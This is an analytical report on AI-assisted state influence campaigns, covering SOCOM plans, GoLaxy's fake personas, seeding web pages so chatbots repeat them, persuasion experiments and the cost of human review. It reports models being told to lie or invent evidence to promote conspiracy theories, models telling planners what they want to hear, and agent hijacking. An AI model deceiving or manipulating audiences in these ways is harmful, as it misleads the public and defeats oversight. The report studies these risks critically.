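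A model most obviously saves labour in writing and translating. Within minutes, it can turn the laboratory report into a leaflet, a radio script and a page of answers in every language spoken in B. It can also invent a detail, which would then appear in every language. RAND's researchers list invented output among the technical risks, so A would still need readers of each language to check the text.

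The known American uses of AI are mostly at this stage. La Tilde's articles are probably one example. In January 2026, Al-Fassel posted a news summary read by a man who almost never blinked, and two specialists told The Intercept that he was probably computer-generated. Another Al-Fassel video ended with an AI-made picture of a futuristic Gaza and drew nearly 1.7 million views.

A might test its messages before publishing them. SOCOM wants to test campaigns on software replicas of individuals and groups, and eventually on "comprehensive models of entire societies". Planners would give a model a leaflet and prompt it to answer as a farmer in B would, including whether the leaflet convinced her. They could test hundreds of versions in an afternoon without showing any of them to a real person.

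The weakness is that simulated farmers may share the same errors, because they all come from the same model. A random poll of 1,000 people is usually within about three percentage points of the truth, because individual quirks cancel out. But if the model's training data contain little writing by farmers in B and a lot by foreigners about them, all 1,000 simulated farmers may be wrong in the same direction, and adding another 1,000 will not help. Emerson Brooking, the former Pentagon adviser, told The Intercept that in understudied countries, military planners may lean heavily on an AI that gives the answers they already want to hear.

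The largest change is in replying to individuals. The State Department's Digital Outreach Team had ten people and could not keep up with its opponents. SOCOM's list includes software that can "respond to post(s), suppress dissenting arguments, and produce source material" for others to cite in support of friendly messages. If A replies to a worried parent with the laboratory report, the parent can weigh it, but burying the parent's post under hundreds of replies hides the argument whether it is right or wrong. None of the passages that The Intercept quoted limits suppression to false arguments.

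SOCOM's spokesman, Dan Lessard, said that the Pentagon's rules for AI ensure accountability "by requiring human oversight and decision-making", and that the command's online operations do not target Americans. "Oversight" could mean that an officer approves a plan, reads a sample of messages or clears every reply. Only clearing every reply would reliably stop a false one before it reached B, but it would also lose much of the speed that SOCOM wants. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that outsiders can divert AI agents from their task, so a hijacked programme could publish things that its sponsor never intended.

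Finally, A would want to know whether the campaign worked. A model can count how often people repeat the rumour before and after the campaign, but the count may fall because people believe the laboratories, because they have lost interest, or because they stopped posting when strangers kept arguing with them. Some of the accounts may also be run by another government's software. The share of families who collect the flour would be better evidence, and A could measure it without a language model.

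### GoLaxy

The closest known match to SOCOM's request comes from GoLaxy, a Beijing company. A research institute linked to the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it in 2010 (Defense One, 2025). In April 2025 a colleague sent Goldstein a link to a cache of GoLaxy's internal documents. Brett Benson, a political scientist who reads Mandarin, helped to interpret them. Vanderbilt University published nearly 400 pages that September as Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*.

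GoLaxy advertises that it collects data and analyses public opinion for Chinese companies and the government. According to The New York Times, the company also claims in the documents that it can reshape opinion on the government's behalf with a product called the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. The system is supposed to gather millions of posts a day, build psychological profiles from them, and use DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to run fake personas that adapt to whoever they are talking to. The documents also list about 2,000 American public figures and 117 members of Congress.

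The evidence is strongest for the data collection, since the documents contain screenshots of the profiles. It is weaker for the persuasion, because GoLaxy has a reason to exaggerate what its product can do and no outsider has measured whether its personas changed anyone's mind. Goldstein and Benson interpret the documents as showing that the system was already in use in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied the account to The New York Times. After the newspaper contacted the company, the two researchers saw pages disappear from its website, including a section on its government relationships. GoLaxy claimed ties to Chinese military and civilian intelligence, but nobody has publicly confirmed that the government directs it.

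GoLaxy is also part of a larger industry. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* traces how that industry began by monitoring opinion inside China and now sells abroad. The same profiles can be used for repression as well as persuasion. Benson (2026) argues in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* that AI lets a state identify individuals as potential threats and suppress them before they dissent.

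William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at RAND, told The Intercept that countering such campaigns "likely requires AI at-scale responses". Khlaaf disagreed with presenting this as defence, arguing that a system that can answer Chinese messaging can do everything the Chinese system does. Both can be right, depending on what the response consists of. If GoLaxy ran fake personas in B to spread the rumour about the flour, A could use models to find those accounts and publish the evidence without running personas of its own. Goldstein now works on ways to tell AI personas from people.

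### What companies have caught

Companies that run models and platforms have better evidence of actual use, because they can see the accounts. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that Iranian, Chinese and Russian operators had used its tools in covert campaigns, none of them particularly successful. The campaigns have since become more elaborate, but not obviously more popular. Brandt points out in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that Russia-linked operators used ChatGPT to help build the fake Burke Institute and listed real experts who had never agreed to appear.

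The Pentagon-linked sites have also used real people's names. In July 2025 Al-Fassel quoted the energy analyst Umud Shokri, who told The Intercept that the site had never contacted him and that he had not known of its link to the US government.

Some state campaigns do attract followers. According to The Diplomat, Meta's report for the first quarter of 2026 covers a China-linked network of 154 Facebook accounts and 23 pages that posed as the work of Taiwanese volunteers and had about 93,000 followers.

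These reports can miss governments that run open models, such as DeepSeek, on their own computers. OpenAI can see what people do with ChatGPT, but these governments leave no record with an American company. The operators whom companies catch may therefore be the careless ones.

### Writing for chatbots to repeat

A government can also reach people through chatbots that it does not control. Chatbots learn from text that their makers collect from the web, and many also search the web before they answer. If a government publishes enough pages on a subject, chatbots may repeat its claims to users who trust them. American military doctrine already includes automated systems among the actors that the military aims to influence.

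In September 2025 an American firm, Clock Tower X, disclosed a $6 million contract to work for Israel. Its filing under the Foreign Agents Registration Act described a campaign against antisemitism in the United States, aimed largely at young people. The work included websites and other content meant to affect how GPT models frame their answers. The filing is good evidence of what Israel paid for, but it does not show that any chatbot's answers changed. The contract is semi-overt at best, because anyone can look up the filing but a student who asks a chatbot about Gaza would have no reason to.

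The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group in London, asked four chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. It reported in October 2025 that about 18 percent of the answers cited sources tied to the Russian state. Loaded questions drew more of these citations than neutral ones. A citation is weaker evidence of Russian influence than an answer that repeats Russian claims as fact, because a chatbot may quote a Russian outlet to report Moscow's position.

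The effect probably depends on how much else has been published on a subject. Suppose, as a simplification, that a chatbot gives equal weight to every page it finds. If only two independent pages discuss the flour in B's language, a sponsor that adds four pages supplies two thirds of the material. If there are 600 independent pages, the same four make up less than one percent. Chatbot answers are therefore easiest to influence in small languages and on obscure disputes. An honest programme could also do the most good there, by publishing the laboratory results under its own name in a language that has almost nothing on the subject.

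Al-Fassel shows how a state's pages can gain respectability without anyone planning it. Its articles are cited as references in Grokipedia, a source that chatbots can read. People have made the same mistake. The Intercept found Al-Fassel cited in a 2024 article in *Survival*, an academic journal on strategy, in a Swiss-based charity's submission to a UN committee on enforced disappearances, and in an annual report by Sweden's defence research agency. A later reader would see a scholar or a government agency vouching for the claim, but the footnote would not include Al-Fassel's note about its American funding.

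### A million conversations

Suppose A wants to hold a million written conversations about the flour. In each one, A sends eight replies of 150 words and the other person writes eight messages of 20 words. At ordinary reading and typing speeds, each conversation would take that person about ten minutes.

Staff holding the conversations one at a time would need 10 million minutes, or about 167,000 hours. At $40 an hour including overheads, this would cost about $6.7 million. A team of ten, each spending 1,600 hours a year in conversation, would need more than ten years.

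Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. In each conversation, the model writes about 1,600 tokens and reads about 15,000, because it must reread its instructions and the whole exchange before every reply. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, which is in the range that American companies have charged for strong models, each conversation costs 7.5 cents for reading and 4 cents for writing. A million conversations would therefore cost about $115,000.

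| | Cost of a million conversations |
|---|---|
| Staff hold them | $6.7 million |
| A model holds them, and nobody checks | $115,000 |
| A model holds them, and staff read one in 100 afterwards | $148,000 |
| A model holds them, and staff read all of them afterwards | $3.4 million |

The last two rows assume that reading a conversation takes five minutes. Some languages need more tokens than English, but even if that tripled the price, the model would cost about a twentieth as much as the staff. Full human review would cost about 29 times as much as the model, so a sponsor trying to save money will be tempted to cut review first. A promise of "human oversight" therefore means little without a figure for how many messages a person reads.

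### Why attention becomes the scarce input

The figures above rest on the assumption that a million people in B want to talk. Suppose A finds them by advertising, pays $5 per thousand views, and one viewer in 2,000 finishes a conversation. These numbers are invented but not pessimistic, because few people want to spend ten minutes discussing flour with a foreign government. A would need two billion views, at a cost of $10 million. If 20 million people in B use the internet, each would have to see the advertisement 100 times on average.

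At the same rate, the 67 million views that the Pentagon-linked news sites received on X, probably with paid promotion, would lead to about 33,500 conversations. Running the model for all of them would cost less than $4,000.

Better text can still help A, mainly by holding people's interest. Halving the price of the model would save A about $58,000, while raising the share of viewers who finish a conversation from one in 2,000 to one in 1,900 would save about $500,000 in advertising. If cheaper models let four governments each send B a hundred times as many messages, people in B, who have no more time to read, will read about as much as before and ignore a larger share of the messages.

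This gives every sponsor a reason to reach people through channels they already use. It can pay local influencers, as Rubio told embassies to do, or write for the chatbots people consult. It can also send invented people into existing conversations, as GoLaxy says its system does. An embassy that identifies itself honestly is at a disadvantage in these conversations, because a stranger in B is more likely to answer an apparent neighbour than an account marked as a foreign government's.

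## Whether AI persuasion favours accurate beliefs

In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that talking to a language model could weaken belief in conspiracy theories. More than 2,000 Americans each described a theory they believed, and GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, argued against it over three exchanges. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had doubted that evidence could shift such beliefs, because they thought people held them to satisfy emotional needs.

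The result of the 2024 experiment encouraged people who wanted to correct false beliefs on a large scale, because a model can answer each person's own evidence in detail. If models also persuaded better when they were right than when they were wrong, a government could send out corrections without worrying much about a rival with the same technology. But the experiment could not test whether models persuade better when they are right, because its model only argued against the theories.

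*Just the Facts* (2026), a later paper, helps to explain why the conversations succeeded by comparing several versions of them. Belief fell much less when the researchers told the model to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Replies of about half the usual length still worked well, and belief fell by 9.1 points on a 100-point scale even when participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them.

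### The same method for false beliefs

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI can strengthen as well as weaken belief in conspiracy theories, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model randomly assigned to argue for or against it, and then rated their belief again. The researchers chose undecided people because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. The results therefore apply less well to people who are already sure.

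The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with nearly all safeguards removed by further training. When the model argued against a theory, belief fell by 12.1 points, and when it argued for one, belief rose by 13.6. The difference in size could have been due to chance. The second experiment, with 814 people, used GPT-4o with its safeguards in place but gave it permission to lie. Belief fell by 12.9 points when the model argued against a theory and rose by 11.9 when it argued for one. The model complied with 97 percent of the requests to promote a theory.

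The truth had one advantage that these averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16 percent of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard arguments for it. Arguing for a theory mostly persuaded people that it might have some truth to it, while arguing against it led a smaller number to largely give it up.

Participants did not seem to notice that the model was misleading them. They rated its arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted a theory, and their trust in AI rose more afterwards. They may have liked the model better because it was agreeing with something they already found partly credible.

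The false beliefs from the first experiment were easy to reverse. The researchers told people afterwards that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. But this correction came within minutes, and the researchers knew what each person had heard. A government usually responds to a rival's campaign later than this, has not seen the private conversations, and must first get people's attention.

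### What a truth constraint does

A truth constraint is an instruction or design that limits a persuading model to claims well supported by the evidence available to it. The third experiment tested a simple one on 818 people by telling the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. Arguing against a theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but arguing for one raised it by only 4.6, about a third of the effect in the first experiment. An AI fact-checker with web access rated 5.9 percent of the model's claims supporting the theories as false, down from 22.8 percent without the constraint.

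The constraint worked in two ways. In about 15 percent of the conversations meant to promote a theory, the model did not promote it. It often began with accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest, belief must have risen by about 7.8 points for the average rise to be 4.6. By this rough arithmetic, about half of the improvement over the second experiment came from the conversations in which the model did not promote the theory, and the other half from the weaker case it made in the rest.

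The remaining effect came mostly from true statements. Costello and colleagues compare it to *paltering*, which means using true statements to mislead. The model could stress suggestive facts, leave out context or place two facts side by side, as Entorno Diario did with the murder and the unfinished hospital in Bogotá. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, promoting a theory still raised belief in it by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three experiments. Requiring a government's AI to make only true claims therefore does not guarantee that people reach a true conclusion.

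The accuracy constraint was also tested on an easy case, since the fact-checker rated 91 percent of the theories as false and 2 percent as true. When the evidence is this one-sided, a model that must be accurate can offer little support for the wrong side. Whether a neighbouring country wants war is a harder case, because honest advocates on both sides would have plenty of evidence to cite. A model also cannot account for unpublished evidence, such as country A's secret attack plan.

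The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, compared four of the most advanced models of early 2026, all with their normal safeguards in place. The researchers gave each model permission to invent evidence.

| Model told to promote a theory | Conversations in which it tried | Its claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
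| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of the conversations where it was told to promote it, and refused in another 15.6 percent. All four companies have since released newer models, so the table is a poor guide to how current ones behave. But it shows that a company can build a capable model that mostly resists such orders, and that ordinary safeguards did not ensure this resistance.

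The fourth experiment also found that the truth had an advantage in what people were willing to say publicly. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they were to share it. After they heard arguments against the theory, the share who would publicly support it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publicly oppose it rose by 22.2 points. Arguments for the theory had much smaller effects. Participants did not publish the posts, but the finding suggests that corrections may slow the spread of a rumour even among people who still partly believe it.

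### More persuasive and less accurate

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with one of 707 political statements, discussed it with one of 19 models and rated it again. The researchers then used AI and professional fact-checkers to check more than 466,000 claims the models had made.

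Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a single 200-word message from the same model. Instructing the models to focus on facts and evidence persuaded people more than instructing them to tell stories or appeal to people's values. Across the experiments, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much it changed people's views.

Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. They also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies, which raised the open models' persuasiveness by 2.3 points and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

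The most persuasive combination of methods produced about 22 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 percent were inaccurate. The average combination produced 5.6 claims, of which 16 percent were inaccurate. The most persuasive combination therefore produced roughly three times as many accurate claims as the average one, and seven times as many inaccurate claims.

False claims seem to be a by-product of this method rather than the reason it works. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. GPT-4o was also about as good at weakening conspiracy beliefs under the truth constraint as without it. If lies add little, a government that wants only to correct errors would give up little persuasiveness by insisting on accuracy.

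Giving the models personal information about the participants made them less than half a point more persuasive on average. The profiles that GoLaxy advertises may help a sponsor find an audience, but this result gives little reason to think they make the arguments much stronger. The training that selects persuasive replies also made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so a government that runs open models to avoid American companies need not lose much persuasive power.

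*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai. The researchers told the model to be respectful and stick to facts.

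According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), the model supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the model supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Despite instructions to be truthful, the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. A government that ordered its model to be accurate could therefore still unintentionally spread more errors on one side of a dispute than the other.

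People are not much help in catching the errors. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in experiments with 6,923 people. The humans included competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had studied the topics and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

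When limited to messages as short and slow as a human's, the AI did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The limit cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether listeners thought a persuader had lied had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were false. Whether the audience hears the truth therefore depends mostly on whoever builds and instructs the model.

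AI can also change beliefs that no evidence could show to be wrong. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot shifted the moral judgements of about 50 people, and the effect was still measurable two weeks later. With so few people, the size of the effect is uncertain. A government could use the same tools to change people's values and call the result a correction.

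### Whether people believe a foreign source

Most of these experiments used a chatbot with no obvious affiliation. People may discount what a correction programme tells them because a foreign government is behind it. No experiment described here tested a chatbot openly run by a foreign government, but several tested something similar.

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, told 403 Americans that they would debate a new chatbot from either an American or a Chinese company. Both groups debated GPT-4o, which argued against each participant's opinion on either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. Participants moved about 10 points towards the model's side. The company's stated nationality made no detectable difference to this shift, although people trusted the supposedly Chinese model less to be honest and well-meaning.

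The researchers excluded people who could not remember the chatbot's name or nationality, so the remaining participants had noticed the label. The study was too small to rule out a modest difference. It also covered only two topics, neither of which gave a Chinese company an obvious reason to mislead Americans. An argument about Taiwan might have produced a different result. People with an inflated and defensive view of their own nation were persuaded less than others, whichever label they saw.

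*Their AI Versus Our AI* (2026) studies the question in China, with a design closer to a correction programme. Its chatbots correct false climate claims that involve rivalry between countries. Participants see a foreign or a domestic AI, with or without the evidence for its correction, and there is a control group. Unlike the American study, this design can separate distrust of foreigners from distrust of unsupported claims.

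Suspicion of a chatbot's motives more clearly reduces its persuasiveness. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six common views that most academic economists reject, such as the view that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to be truthful, tried to change their minds. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned against their political party and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a leading politician from the other party.

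This warning cut persuasion by 28 percent. Without it, 34.4 percent of people gave up the misconception entirely, compared with 22.1 percent of those who saw it. People who saw the warning wrote more and argued more, so they were still engaged. A neutral notice that AI can be biased despite its makers' efforts made no detectable difference.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning that people can prompt a model to persuade or manipulate, and that the model may present only one side. The warning did not mention political parties. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings of this kind cut attitude change by about 48 percent. Also telling people which side the model would argue made no significant difference.

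Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested two kinds of disclosure with 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom. A campaign's chatbot moved support for a policy by 12.6 points with no disclosure and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label of the kind the European Union has designed. The effect fell to 6.3 points when people also read the chatbot's purpose and instructions. These participants judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it.

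| What people learned | Topic | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company made the chatbot (Liu and colleagues) | Surveillance, social media | None detected |
| The content is AI-generated (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Policy issues | None of any size |
| AI may be biased despite its makers' efforts (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Economic misconceptions | None detected |
| The chatbot leans against your party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Economic misconceptions | Down 28% |
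| Models can have instructions to persuade you (Orchinik and Rand) | Political issues | Down about 48% |
| The chatbot's purpose and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Policy issues | Down by half |
| This AI will try to persuade you (*Just the Facts*) | Conspiracy theories | None detected |

These results are compatible. A label should change how much people believe a speaker only if it is evidence about what the speaker would say if the claim were false, as the embassy's name was in the case of the factory's waste water. The nationality of the company behind a chatbot is much weaker evidence about whether the chatbot's argument on social media is honest. An "AI-generated" label gave the British participants almost no new information, because at least 98 percent of every group already knew they were talking to a machine. The warnings that worked gave people a reason to doubt the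 chatbot's motives.

The conspiracy experiments seem to be an exception, since participants knew the AI would try to persuade them and changed their minds anyway. The most likely reason is the subject matter. Someone who learns that a chatbot is meant to persuade them about housing policy can reasonably assume that it is leaving out good arguments for the other side, but most conspiracy theories have few good arguments to leave out. Orchinik and Rand caution that their warning may work differently on factual beliefs. The economic misconceptions fall between policy questions and conspiracy theories, because several are partly policy disputes and the warning about party bias also gave people an opponent to resist.

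A correction programme that discloses its sponsor and purpose will therefore probably lose some of its effect, but the loss is likely to be smaller when the programme corrects plain facts with strong evidence. The loss in the British study may be larger than an open programme would have, because the disclosure also revealed that the campaign had told its chatbot to hide its purpose.

Warnings also weaken accurate messages. Participants in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study held views that most economists reject, and the chatbot had instructions to tell the truth, so the warning left more of them with the misconception. A government that wanted its citizens to ignore an honest foreign correction could get a similar result by truthfully telling them that the correction came from a rival state.

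### How long the effects last

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect on their political opinions remained.

Much less of the effect remained in the later comparison of AI with human persuaders. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, a median of ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, the AI raised more money for a children's charity than professional fundraisers did, but after about four and a half months neither had a detectable effect on new donations.

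The 2024 effect on conspiracy beliefs faded less, with little or no decline over two months. The studies are not directly comparable, but a plausible reason for the difference is that people keep hearing both sides of a live political argument, whereas someone who has learned why a conspiracy theory is wrong may hear little more about it. A security-related rumour that a rival government keeps repeating would be more like the political argument, so the effect of one correction might not last.

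### Persuasion in ordinary use

In almost all of these experiments, paid volunteers had a conversation they had agreed to. The results therefore measure how well AI persuades people who are already paying attention, rather than members of a foreign public who might scroll past a message.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came much closer to everyday conditions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with the usual features of commercial ones and recruited 3,160 registered American voters, who used it for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's opinion on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could raise the subject naturally. The other groups used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of their members had one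 conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their opinion.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, this meant about 1 percentage point for hidden persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

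The main obstacle was that the subject seldom came up. The hidden chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Subjects that governments care about may come up even less often. Economic problems made up 1.8 percent of conversations on the platform, and the war in Iran 0.7 percent.

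The users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many of the hidden arguments as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no further. A passing mention is a weaker form of persuasion than a long discussion full of evidence. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group rated theirs, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

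The experiment may overstate or understate the effect. Participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week and knew they were in a study, and few Americans have firm opinions on basic income. On the other hand, a company that trained its model specifically to persuade, or fed it biased sources, might do better, and the hidden instructions were cautious because a pushier chatbot would have been easier to detect. The study is still the best available evidence on what a government could achieve by secretly instructing a popular chatbot, and it suggests the effect would be small. It tested opinion on a policy, so it leaves open whether a brief factual correction would do better in ordinary use.

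Limited reach also reduces the effect of open corrections. If country A managed a million conversations about its flour in a country with 20 million internet users, and each lowered belief in the infertility rumour by 12 points, as in the conspiracy experiments, the average belief among internet users would fall by 0.6 points. If this effect faded as much as the effect on political opinions did in the ten-month follow-up, less than 0.1 points would remain.

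That average may be the wrong measure for a rumour, because A needs to reach only the people who are considering refusing the flour. If all million were undecided and 16 percent of them moved by 40 points or more, as in the first conspiracy experiment, 160,000 people would have largely changed their minds. But the people most willing to spend ten minutes with a foreign government's chatbot are probably those who already distrusted it least.

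## The risks at scale and the safeguards proposed

If AI persuasion usually shifts a foreign public's beliefs only slightly, a government gains little to offset the side effects. Several of those side effects also grow with the number of messages, whether or not anyone changes their mind.

### Mistakes that spread faster

Suppose country A is still answering the rumour that its flour makes women infertile, and its briefing for the language model wrongly states that every batch passed the laboratory tests. The model would repeat that mistake in a million conversations. Human staff with the same briefing would repeat it too, but they might start to doubt it after hearing from a few angry doctors in B.

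A's planners may not learn of the mistake from the model either, because models tend to go along with their users. Emerson Brooking worries about this happening to planners who know little about the country they are addressing. Users can also overrule a model that objects. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes someone in a Russian state media operation whose model flagged claims as unverified. The user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. That user meant to deceive, but an honest official in a hurry could give the same instruction.

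A could use AI to find errors as well as spread them, for example by telling a second model to look for evidence against the briefing. This would catch claims that published sources contradict, but it would not help if the only contrary evidence was unpublished and held by a doctor in B.

Rewarding persuasion can also produce misleading messages without anyone intending to mislead. Suppose a contractor tests 20 versions of a message, two of which overstate the evidence. A version picked at random would have a 10 percent chance of overstating it. But if overstating raises a version's test score by one standard deviation on average, the top-scoring version will overstate the evidence about 40 percent of the time.

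The experiments are somewhat reassuring, because a model told to make up information was no more persuasive than before. If overstatement doesn't raise the score, the chance stays at 10 percent. But training models to choose their most persuasive replies did make them somewhat less accurate, so a sponsor should measure accuracy separately.

Speed makes both problems harder to catch. If A held its million conversations in one week, the model would write eight million replies. At 30 seconds each, reading them would take about 67,000 hours, the full-time work of nearly 1,700 people that week. OpenAI accepts in its principles for national security partnerships that human reviewers may defer to a system or "lack the bandwidth" to assess its output.

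Anthropic's report includes a small example of what happens without review. A man in Bangladesh wrote one program to request invented news stories from Claude, Anthropic's model, in fixed batches and another to schedule the resulting videos a month ahead. Even an honest programme that scheduled content this far ahead without review could publish a claim that was accurate when written but wrong by the time it appeared.

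Reading even a small sample of conversations helps catch mistakes that the model keeps repeating. If staff read one conversation in 100 as they happen, they will see such a mistake, on average, after about 100 people have heard it. They still have to recognise it as a mistake, and they will usually miss a detail that the model invents only once.

### Audiences at home and abroad

American law bars the military from aiming propaganda at Americans, but they can still see propaganda posted online for foreign audiences. A larger concern is that a government could use the same staff and software to influence its own citizens. Anthropic found three Iranian state-aligned operations working on a "soft war" programme meant to shape opinion at home and abroad. One, in Mashhad, repackaged the security services' public reporting under personas with no visible link to the services and promoted it on more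 than 100 channels on Iranian platforms.

Iran has nothing like the American bans, so this does not show that American programmes would do the same. A chatbot can also avoid the home audience in a way a website cannot, because its sponsor can instruct it to end the conversation when someone mentions living in the sponsor's country. This would not exclude people who never mention it.

Foreign audiences have less protection. A voter in A who dislikes the flour programme can vote against the government that runs it, but a mother in B cannot. OpenAI's principles have the same gap. They leave hard decisions about protecting people to governments that are "accountable to their publics", and their ban on mass surveillance covers a government's own population and other people within its jurisdiction, but not people in B.

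Most foreign policy affects people who had no vote on it, and tariffs and sanctions usually affect them more than a chatbot does. People in the target country also have their own government to object on their behalf, and they can ignore an embassy they distrust. But they can ignore it only if they know the embassy is speaking, so the lack of a vote matters most when the sponsor is hidden. A sponsor could give them some say by including them on the body that audits the programme and by publishing their complaints.

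### When people stop believing true statements

When a hidden campaign is exposed, readers have reason to doubt everything its sponsor has told them, including the accurate parts. AI widens the damage, because a model can pose as a particular person to people who know him. Anthropic describes an operation aligned with the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition movement, that cloned a real activist's account and held live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. Once those contacts learn of this, they have reason to doubt genuine messages from the activist too. B's government could also dismiss a real critic as one of A's AI personas.

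American officials had the same worry when they objected to the military's fake personas in 2022, but they were describing a possible loss of credibility rather than a measured one. The damage also depends on people hearing about the exposure, and many won't. A signed programme avoids most of this risk because it has no hidden sponsor to expose, though it will still lose credibility if its claims prove false.

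In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads U.S. Special Operations Command, told a conference in Honolulu that simple AI tools were undermining military and civilian leaders' trust in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. He said this would make it harder for the United States to build the "unity of effort" it needs to deter an attack. His staff had made AI fakes of him as a prank, and he thought outsiders probably could not have told they were fake. A military counter-intelligence official predicted that "every source of information will become increasingly suspect."

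The danger is greatest in a crisis. Suppose countries A and B have both mobilised, and a video shows A's tanks returning to barracks. B's leaders think there is a 50 percent chance that A is really withdrawing. When fakes were hard to make, such a video might have appeared 90 percent of the time if A was withdrawing and 5 percent of the time if it was not, so it should have raised their estimate to about 95 percent. If fakes are now so easy to make that the video would appear 60 percent of the time even if A was not withdrawing, it should raise their estimate only to 60 percent, and A may fail to reassure B even when it is telling the truth.

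These numbers are invented, and the evidence for the risk is mainly officials' testimony. Leaders of powerful states also have satellites and other intelligence to check a video against. Bradley cited the rescue of a downed American pilot in April as an example of what better-combined intelligence makes possible. Smaller governments often have less intelligence to check a video against, and frightened members of the public have only the videos.

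A former State Department intelligence official told Defense One that the United States had also given up offices that monitored foreign influence, leaving it "largely flying blind". Bradley's command hopes to buy its own deepfake tools within five to seven years, according to The Intercept's account of its wish list.

### Whether to match a rival's system

A government that calls its hidden messaging "correction" makes it easier for others to do the same. Iran's operators tied their work to an official doctrine known as "explanatory jihad", which treats propaganda as a religious and strategic duty. In Malaysia, Anthropic found a platform that posed as a tool against disinformation while running about a thousand fake accounts. An Istanbul technology company sold access to it, and its operators used census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies.

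American programmes are not to blame for these cases. Russia's 2000 doctrine referred to giving foreigners "trustworthy information", and rivals have rarely needed an American precedent. But the United States cannot credibly object to a practice it follows itself, and governments still deciding whether to adopt it have one less reason to hold back.

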